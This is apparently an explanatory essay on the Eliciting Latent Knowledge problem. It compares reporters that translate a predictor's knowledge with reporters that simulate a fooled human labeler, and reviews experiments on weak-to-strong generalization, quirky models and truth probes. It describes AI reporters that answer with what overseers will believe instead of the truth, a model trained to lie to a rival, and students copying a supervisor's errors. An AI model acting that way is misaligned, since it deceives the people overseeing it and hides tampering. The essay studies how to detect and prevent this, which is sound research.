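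Suppose a predictor works through a 50-minute episode in order, at 2 × 10¹³ steps per minute. At minute 10, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. The screen rips at minute 45, so a labeler who watches the whole video knows about the theft. After 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, a translator can answer that the diamond is gone. A simulator has to find out whether the labeler will ever see a clue, which takes 9 × 10¹⁴ steps. Both give the right answer, but the penalty favors the translator.

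### The robber who tampers first

The weakness of this penalty is that a reporter can decide how far to read as it goes. It can go through the predictor's variables in order and stop when reading more would improve its answer too little to justify the extra steps. When each new variable takes a huge amount of computation, the reporter has good reason to search hard for an argument that already determines the answer, which might come from a fast, rough simulation that is sometimes confident enough to rely on.

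An honest reporter would answer "safe" once it had an argument that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter can often stop sooner if it answers "safe" upon finding an argument that *either* the diamond is safe *or* the human will believe it is.

The robber in the discussion of read-out rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Suppose the robber rigs the camera at minute 5 and decides whether to steal at minute 40. Under the looser rule, the reporter can answer "safe" at minute 5, after 10¹⁴ steps, because the human will believe the diamond is safe whatever the robber does. An honest reporter has to continue to minute 40, which takes 8 × 10¹⁴ steps. If the robber takes the diamond, the faster reporter has given the false answer that ARC wanted to prevent.

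This reporter can contain a complete translator, because it has to recognize a safe diamond in the predictor's variables to use the first half of its rule. The containment argument still fails, because the reporter doesn't run the translator to the end on every question. The second half of the rule makes the program longer but lets it stop sooner, so C(E) is negative when measured in steps.

The reporter would learn the looser rule only if it saved time somewhere in training, which could easily happen in harmless episodes. Suppose a technician replaces the live picture with a recording for half an hour of maintenance, and nobody touches the diamond. The rule lets the reporter stop when the recording starts and still correctly answer "safe". An honest reporter would have to follow the technician until the end.

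Engineers could remove such episodes, or add others in which an operator rigs the camera and then really takes the diamond. The operator would label the added episodes "gone", so the looser rule would get them wrong. But the reporter could instead answer with whatever the person who writes the label will believe. This new rule would be correct whenever an operator staged the theft, but would still fail when the SmartVault used an attack that no operator understood.

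The rule can be looser still if training uses only labels that people are confident about. The reporter can then answer "safe" once it establishes that the human is very unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is gone, without establishing that the human will believe the diamond is safe.

### Reporters that translate some facts and simulate others

The robber example involves one shortcut that bypasses a translator. A reporter could also switch between translation and simulation depending on the question. A penalty on running time favors switching if the reporter can quickly determine which method will be faster.

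Suppose the predictor represents most facts in terms close to human ones but has a newer method of prediction for the rest. Using invented numbers, 90 percent of the questions concern familiar facts and 10 percent depend on the new method:

| Reporter | Steps, familiar facts | Steps, new method | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates everything | 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Simulates everything | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
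| Switches between them | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

The mixed reporter is about nine times as fast as either of the others. But it has to store both the human's model and part of the translator, so a strong enough penalty on length would outweigh its speed advantage.

A length penalty can also produce a mixture of translation and simulation, as in the earlier example of a predictor that starts with gliders and later adds cells. The reporter may keep its translation of gliders and simulate the human for whatever the predictor represents as cells. The Alignment Research Center calls such separate methods of prediction "modes".

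The predictor might contain its own translator between the modes. For instance, it might simulate most of the grid with gliders and convert them to cells where it needs more detail. A reporter that already understood gliders could then use this conversion to understand cells. ARC replies that the predictor may do better by using the same bits to improve the new mode until it replaces the old one. This objection is reasonable in the worst case, but a real predictor that uses both modes for a long time might well learn to convert between them, since its two forecasts would otherwise often conflict.

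The earlier proposal to compress the predictor's state could also lead to a mixture, but for a different reason. The most compact record that still answers the engineers' questions uses a code fitted to human expectations, in which an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. With the labeler's earlier probabilities, "no theft" (0.99) takes about 0.01 bits, while a concealed theft (0.00001) takes about 17. Storing what the human would believe therefore takes less space than storing a truth the human finds incredible. But where calculating the human's beliefs takes too long, the compressor may do better to look up what happened.

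A reporter that translates in some cases and simulates human labelers in others could be hard to recognize. If engineers tested it on surprising facts that they could later verify, it might pass every test by translating. But it would be most likely to simulate where translation is hardest, and that may include attacks that no person understands, because the predictor may use its least familiar concepts for them.

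Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. This might help, because if the reporters switched to simulation at different points, it would be enough for one of them to translate a given fact. The researchers warn that this stops working if training rewards any reporter for saying alarming things or for disagreeing with the others. It also wouldn't help if one part of the predictor were so hard to translate that every reporter simulated there.

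### Separating the translator from the shortcuts

None of these reporters is safe to rely on, but Christiano and colleagues still count it as progress if a penalty makes a bad reporter translate internally. They accept that honesty may never be exactly the strategy with the lowest total. They think the hardest part is "finding any question at all to which direct translation is the answer". Once the best strategy includes translation, engineers can try to isolate it.

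This would be fairly simple if the engineers knew the shortcuts. They could search for a component that scores well when combined with the shortcuts, then use that component alone. Because translation is part of the best strategy by assumption, the penalty would keep the search from ending with a human simulator. In practice, the engineers won't know the shortcuts in advance, since these depend on the predictor, the human's model and the data.

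Christiano and colleagues therefore turn to imitative generalization, the method in which gradient descent searches for new beliefs that people then adopt. If z is a possible change to those beliefs, xᵢ an example and yᵢ its correct answer, the search looks for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P is the person's judgment of probability. The first term favors changes the person finds plausible, and the second favors changes that help the person predict the data. A later discussion of an early version of this idea, *notes on learning the prior*, treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan for alignment.

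To isolate the translator, engineers would ask an assisted person to play the reporter's game, which is to match the labels while keeping the penalty low. They would search for information that helps the person win, and might find two notes. One says that variables 38 and 187 of the predictor are equal exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal. The other says to answer "safe" and stop if the camera can show nothing but a diamond. The person would use both notes during the game. Afterwards, the engineers would ask for the most accurate answer instead of the best score, and the person would ignore the second note.

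This avoids taking apart a finished reporter, whose translator and shortcuts might be impossible to separate. The search produces new information in a form that people can use. It also makes the counterargument easier to satisfy, because translation only has to be part of whatever performs best, rather than beat every kind of simulation by itself.

Christiano and colleagues called it plausible, but less than 50 percent likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to use knowledge of translation. This estimate covers only the first step of their method. They were most hopeful about combining penalties on computation time and on late variables with checks for consistency across situations. In the same 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. His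 coauthors had different views.

The rest of the method works only if imitative generalization finds strategies for the game at least as well as ordinary gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues think it might do better, because it can draw on human judgment about what is plausible. But putting the strategies into a form that people can use may take more computation than building them directly into a network. If it takes far more, developers will have a strong reason to use the ordinary reporter.

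The notes would also have to describe the variables correctly. Suppose a note describes variable 512 as showing whether the diamond is safe, when it shows whether a viewer will think so. The person would still use this note when asked for the truth, and would therefore give the same answers as a human simulator. The penalties have to make such a note less useful in the game than a correct one.

A mixed reporter translates familiar facts and simulates the human elsewhere. If that is the best strategy, nothing pushes the search to find a translation for the remaining facts. An engineer could get an excellent translator for ordinary burglaries and still have none for the attack on the camera's memory. The penalties therefore also have to make translation useful for the facts people can't check, even though the training labels cover only the facts they can.

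## How easily do trained models imitate the people who label their data?

Most of the sizes and running times given so far are invented, but experiments on trained models supply some measurements. They cover how large a model has to be to predict people's choices, how readily a model copies a supervisor's mistakes, and how deep in a network a simple classifier can find the truth. None of them compares the total size and running time of a human simulator with those of a direct translator. Nearly all use models that learned from human text, which reduces the size or running time that both reporters need.

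### Predicting people's choices

The best measurements of the resources needed to model people come from Centaur, a language model trained to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, turned the records of 160 experiments into text, covering about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play next. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. They kept the model's 70 billion original parameters fixed and trained only small added matrices with about 105 million parameters, or 0.15 percent of that number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

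The score for each choice is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower scores are better. These are the averages:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, a number absent from training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
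| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means the model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64 percent, and 0.58 means 56 percent. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of options. Centaur has the best score in every row, but its score on logical reasoning may still be poor. If those questions had five possible answers, as questions in the law school admission test do, giving every answer the same probability would score 1.61. A smaller version of Centaur, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, predicted people well in experiments close to its training data but less reliably in unfamiliar ones.

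We can use these figures to estimate how many bits a simulator needs. At 16 bits per parameter, the added matrices take about 1.7 billion bits, which happens to be close to the billion bits assumed earlier for the human's model. But those bits only cover the improvement in score from 0.58 to 0.44. The original Llama already predicts people fairly well, and a simulator that couldn't build on such a model would need to store much more.

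Centaur needs little computation to predict a choice. The records contain about 24 tokens of text per choice, so at two operations per parameter per token, each additional choice takes about 3 × 10¹² operations. The earlier estimate for reproducing five seconds of a labeler's thought was 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 1,500 times as many. Centaur's predictions are far from exact, but this comparison suggests that predicting an answer can take much less computation than reproducing the thought behind it.

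A model of a human doing a narrow task can also be very small. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological model of slot-machine choices with only three adjustable numbers: how fast a participant learns, how consistently they choose the option that looks better, and what they expect at the start. This is weak evidence about the SmartVault, however, because psychologists design such tasks to require little knowledge of the world, and a labeler watching the vault needs much more.

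Namazova and colleagues also found that a model can predict people's choices well and still simulate people poorly. Centaur normally predicts each choice from the person's real earlier choices. The researchers instead let Centaur play alone, adding its own choices to its input. In one task, the first slot machine paid out 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and after 50 rounds these rates swapped. People change machines within several rounds of such a swap, but in some runs Centaur never did. A trivial model that usually repeats the last choice has the same weakness, yet it predicts most of a person's choices correctly because people seldom switch.

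The researchers then tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Participants have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. A model built for this test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur took the test itself, it made many more errors than people do.

The two groups disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do in a task where people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce the effect of having more rounds left, which is possible even when average scores are similar.

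A reporter answers one question at a time, so its errors don't build up over a long sequence, but it also can't extrapolate from a run of the labeler's recent choices. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that Centaur produced useful simulations for a close variant of one of its training tasks, partly because participants got no feedback and each choice was independent of the last. Many labeling questions have both features. The paper also predicts that the simulations will get worse as tasks move further from the training data, and recommends using human participants for those tasks.

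A human simulator needs only a model of behavior, so Centaur is useful evidence here even though some psychologists reject it as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco, 2025) argues that it leads toward a model of behavior without cognition. It matters more here that Centaur's data leave out each participant's age, personality and background. Centaur can adapt to an individual only through that person's earlier choices, whereas a reporter might have to learn the habits of a few particular labelers.

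### Answering as someone who knows less

In these experiments, Centaur had roughly the same information as the participants. A human simulator attached to a superhuman predictor, by contrast, has to answer as someone who knows much less than the predictor. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, near a character who speaks no Spanish. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model playing the character receives the Spanish sentence and a record of which languages the character knows.

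Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, such as a different object in a different place. A reply that mentions its own scene's hidden fact may be a leak or a lucky guess. Zhang therefore subtracted the rate at which replies mention the twin's fact, which shows how often guessing produces a match.

Eleven open-weight models, each with at most 40 billion parameters, leaked speech the character couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech the character couldn't hear 72 points more often. Most of these models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive. Larger models were sometimes worse. In the Qwen3.5 family, the leak rose from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points at 9 billion.

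Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked, and three of them stayed at or below one point. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked at 26 points with low reasoning effort when the character didn't know the language. High reasoning effort reduced this to 3 points, so more inference improved the simulation in that case. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma-4-31B's leak from 0 to 62 points.

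The leak stopped when Zhang gave the models only what the character could observe. Observation read-out prevents the same leak in ARC's human simulator. A reporter that worked from the predictor's whole state instead would have to learn to ignore most of it.

Leaks could even help the engineers. If a reporter imitates the labeler badly, it might include facts the labeler doesn't know. Training on easy questions wouldn't correct this, because the labeler knows the relevant facts there, so the reporter might reveal the truth about an undetected theft. But engineers can't rely on such leaks, since the strongest models in the experiment mostly answered without using facts the character didn't know. Zhang also prompted existing models rather than training reporters, which might easily learn the boundary between what the labeler does and doesn't know from labels that depend on it.

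### When a supervisor's errors are easy to copy

A simulator gains an advantage in training when e, the share of labels with predictable errors, is greater than λC(E), the penalty for predicting them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran experiments that come close to testing this condition. They trained a small model on correct answers to stand in for the human supervisor. It then labeled new questions, making some mistakes, and they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute varied by a factor of ten million.

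They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same large model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is 60 percent accurate, the student 75 percent and the ceiling 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also be 60 percent accurate, so it would recover none of the gap.

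On 22 sets of language questions, students usually recovered more than 20 percent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than 50 percent. On chess puzzles, students trained by the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of it. On the third task, reward modeling, students recovered only about 10 percent. A reward model predicts which of several chatbot replies a human rater would prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots, so they are human simulators in everyday use. But the correct answer in this task is itself a human judgment, so the result reflects how hard it is to bring out a model's ability to predict raters, not whether the model would report the truth over a rater's opinion.

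Burns and colleagues measured how much students imitated their supervisors by counting how often the two gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right 70 percent of the time, a student that is always right agrees with it 70 percent of the time. A student that agrees with it 80 percent of the time must have copied at least a third of the supervisor's errors. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so in those cases the students had copied some errors.

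The student models had usually learned the task before they learned to imitate their supervisor's errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks by 15 percentage points. This suggests that in these experiments the supervisor's errors were harder to learn than the task.

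Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to store them. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports the same trend. Burns and colleagues warn against concluding that models become less prone to imitation as they grow, which would support the counterargument. Their students had never learned to predict the mistakes of small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people.

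They therefore made the errors easier or harder to copy. In one test, the supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced those labels with equally inaccurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they put all the errors on the longest questions. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned the errors of a small model.

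The most extreme test ended each prompt with the supervisor's answer, in a form such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying a word. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Adding a training term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers raised the share to about 80 percent on the original questions, but to only about 5 percent when the prompt included the supervisor's answer.

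In terms of the earlier condition, the added sentence left e unchanged and cut C(E) almost to zero. It removed the work of read-out, modeling the supervisor and inference, and the students switched to imitation. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea behind the counterargument, because the difficulty of imitation had kept the students from copying errors. We can't tell from this result how difficult it would be to imitate a human supervisor, or which of the three parts accounts for most of the difficulty.

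Later theory supports the view that systematic errors are the dangerous ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, for the kinds of models it studies, simply training a strong model on weak labels does not lead to the true answers, even with unlimited data. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (2026) examines misleading patterns, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object, and finds that the student's advantage over its teacher shrinks as the proportions of these patterns in their training data diverge. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the failure that matters most here, in which a strong model becomes confidently wrong on questions in its teacher's blind spots.

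*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used labels from real people on a task where language models do much better than humans. Five annotators were right on 60 percent of the test questions. A method that used no human labels reached 80 percent, as good as training on correct answers. Giving the model the human labels as examples left much of its ability unused. But the method works only when the model already has the relevant concept. It failed when the "right" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to that rule.

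### Finding the truth in a model that gives wrong answers

Other researchers train a model to answer truthfully in one context and wrongly in another, then look for the truth in its internal activations using a probe, a small classifier that is about the simplest reporter possible. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The models answer correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic error if the name is "Bob". On addition questions, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

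The probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They have the same ambiguity as ARC's reporter. A probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same on Alice's questions and differ only on Bob's.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best type of probe, trained on easy questions, scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to detect Bob's answers scored 0.53 on those questions, and one trained and tested on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the easy-question probe recovered about three quarters of the difference between these two scores. More capable base models gave better results. Varied wording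 made the task harder. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the average recovery fell from 63 to 41 percent when the questions were phrased in many different ways.

The layer being probed mattered most. Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth regardless of the name in the prompt, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

These experiments mainly test how easily a probe can read out an answer the model has already computed. A quirky model computes Bob's answer itself, so a probe that reports it needs no model of Bob and does no inference. A linear probe has one weight for each number in a layer's activations, which is a few thousand in models of this size. A probe for the truth and a probe for Bob's answer are therefore equally long and equally fast, so a penalty on the reporter's own length or running time can't separate them. The penalty on variables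 that the predictor computes late could separate them, and it would favor the truth if the truth is available in the middle layers and Bob's answer only near the end.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested the same ambiguity in a simpler game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and tell a rival the opposite. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter. One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, lied to the rival on every test trial.

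A probe trained only on ally trials and applied to the last layer scored 0.006 on rival trials, ranking them almost perfectly backward. A probe for the answer the model is supposed to give would do the same. Probes trained the same way on earlier layers ranked the rival trials correctly. When Jayabahu added rival trials with truthful labels to the training data, the last-layer probe scored 1.000. These labels serve the same purpose as labels from a vault operator who stages a theft. The added trials also roughly doubled the number of training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two possible answers.

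In another test, two probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B both made no mistakes on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes differed only in the system prompt Jayabahu used when collecting their training data. Two reporters of the same size can therefore both answer easy questions perfectly and still give opposite answers on the questions that matter.

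A stated value is a weak stand-in for hidden knowledge, because a probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu therefore tried a value that the model has to infer. For example, the prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the value is 1 if the first is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, which has about 40 layers, probes trained on both kinds of trial detected the stated value perfectly by layer 4. They did no better than chance on the inferred value through layer 16, but detected it perfectly by layer 24. A translator can reuse the predictor's inference, but only from layers where the predictor has already made it.

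This narrows the gap that a penalty on late variables could use. In a second run of the inferred-value test, probes trained only on ally trials scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer sampled, so reading an earlier layer wouldn't have helped. That run's evidence is weaker because the model lied on only about half the rival trials and answered about a quarter of the ally trials incorrectly.

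Other tests of whether probes carry over from easy questions to hard ones have had mixed results. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad exam benchmark than probes trained on the benchmark itself. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some contained a feature that stood out more than truth, as a labeler's opinion easily could. Some had far more of one answer than the other, and some included questions without a well-defined answer. No method they tried worked reliably on any of these, and combining methods helped only partly.

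### What human text changes

Nearly all these models learned from human-written text, so they contain human concepts and a good deal of information about how people think. This makes both reporters easier to build. A translator can be a single linear probe because the network already represents something close to the human idea of a true statement. A simulator can be a small addition to Llama because it shares weights with a model trained on a vast amount of human conversation. ARC's difficult case is a predictor whose concepts are foreign to us, and a language model is about as far from that as a predictor can be.

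Burns and colleagues point out a related problem. Their student models may have seen human-level answers to many of the test questions during pretraining, so the knowledge was easy to bring out. A superhuman model may have worked out its most important knowledge without reading it anywhere.

One experiment used images instead of text. The students were image models from a family called DINO, which learn from pictures without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right on 56.6 percent of test images. A simple classifier on top of the best DINO model reached 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels and 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels, which closes about 42 percent of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and 74.9 percent. So a student can do better than its supervisor without having read human text. But the students still learned from photographs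 of things people choose to photograph, and nothing in the experiment required them to model a person.

The errors in most of these experiments also come from small networks, reward training or made-up rules. Bob's way of adding is much simpler than a security guard's beliefs about a vault. We therefore can't tell from these measurements whether the translator will eventually need as many resources as the simulator as the predictor grows.

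### An experiment that would measure both costs

The following design would address that question. It uses the two contexts from the quirky models and the twin scenes from the role-playing study, but its predictors learn from an artificial world, without any human text.

Researchers would write a simulated world in which large objects consist of parts, parts consist of cells, and each level has its own rules. A camera shows the world as a coarse picture. Certain rare arrangements of cells, called attacks, corrupt the camera so that the picture no longer matches the world. The researchers would then train predictors with 10⁷, 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ parameters to forecast the video. The fine-grained rules should improve the forecasts slightly, so that training rewards larger predictors for learning them. The researchers would count only attacks that a predictor forecasts correctly.

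The labeler would be a program whose model of the world covers objects but not cells. The researchers would know the program's exact length and number of steps, and could change either. They would train a second set of predictors on videos in which the labeler's answers also appear on a screen. Comparing the two sets would show how much a simulator saves by reusing the predictor's model of the labeler.

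For each predictor, they would train translators on the true answers and simulators on the labeler's answers, with attacks included in both cases. They would then look for the smallest network of each kind that gets 99 percent of the answers right, and separately for the one that uses the fewest operations. To divide the simulator's cost into its parts, they could give it progressively more help. The sizes here are invented:

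| What the simulator receives | What it still has to do | Smallest network |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's state | read-out, human model, inference | 1.5 million parameters |
| The video | human model, inference | 1.2 million |
| The video and a module that scores possible explanations | inference | 0.3 million |
| The labeler's final beliefs | give the answer | almost none |

In this example, read-out takes 0.3 million parameters, the human model 0.9 million and inference 0.3 million. The division is approximate because one part of a network can serve two purposes. The researchers would train 1,200 reporters, most of them tiny compared with the predictors. For each of eight predictors, in two sets of four, they would train four versions of the simulator and one translator, each at ten sizes with three repetitions.

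The change in the reporters' sizes from one predictor to the next matters most. Suppose the smallest translator grows from 15,000 parameters for the smallest predictor to 150,000 for the largest, while the simulator stays at 1.5 million. The translator then grows as the cube root of the predictor's size. If that continued, the two reporters would be equally large for a predictor with 10¹³ parameters. This estimate is very sensitive to the growth rate. If the translator started from the same 15,000 parameters but grew as the square root, the two would be equally large at 10¹¹ predictor parameters, and if it grew as the fourth root, at 10¹⁵.

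A last set of reporters would train only on easy questions, under a penalty on size or running time. Pairs of episodes would then show whether each reporter had become a translator or a simulator. In one kind of pair, the video is the same but the object is missing in only one episode, so only the translator's answer changes. In the other kind, the object is safe in both episodes but a corrupted camera makes it seem to vanish in one, so only the simulator's answer changes. If the translator was smaller in the earlier measurements but training under a size penalty still produced simulators, gradient descent must favor simulators for some reason other than size.

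The smallest network that training finds may be larger than the smallest one that exists, so every measured size would be an upper bound. Training might also be worse at finding small translators than small simulators, or the reverse, which would distort the comparison. The researchers could check for this by writing a translator and a simulator by hand for the smallest predictor, if they could first work out how it represents the world.
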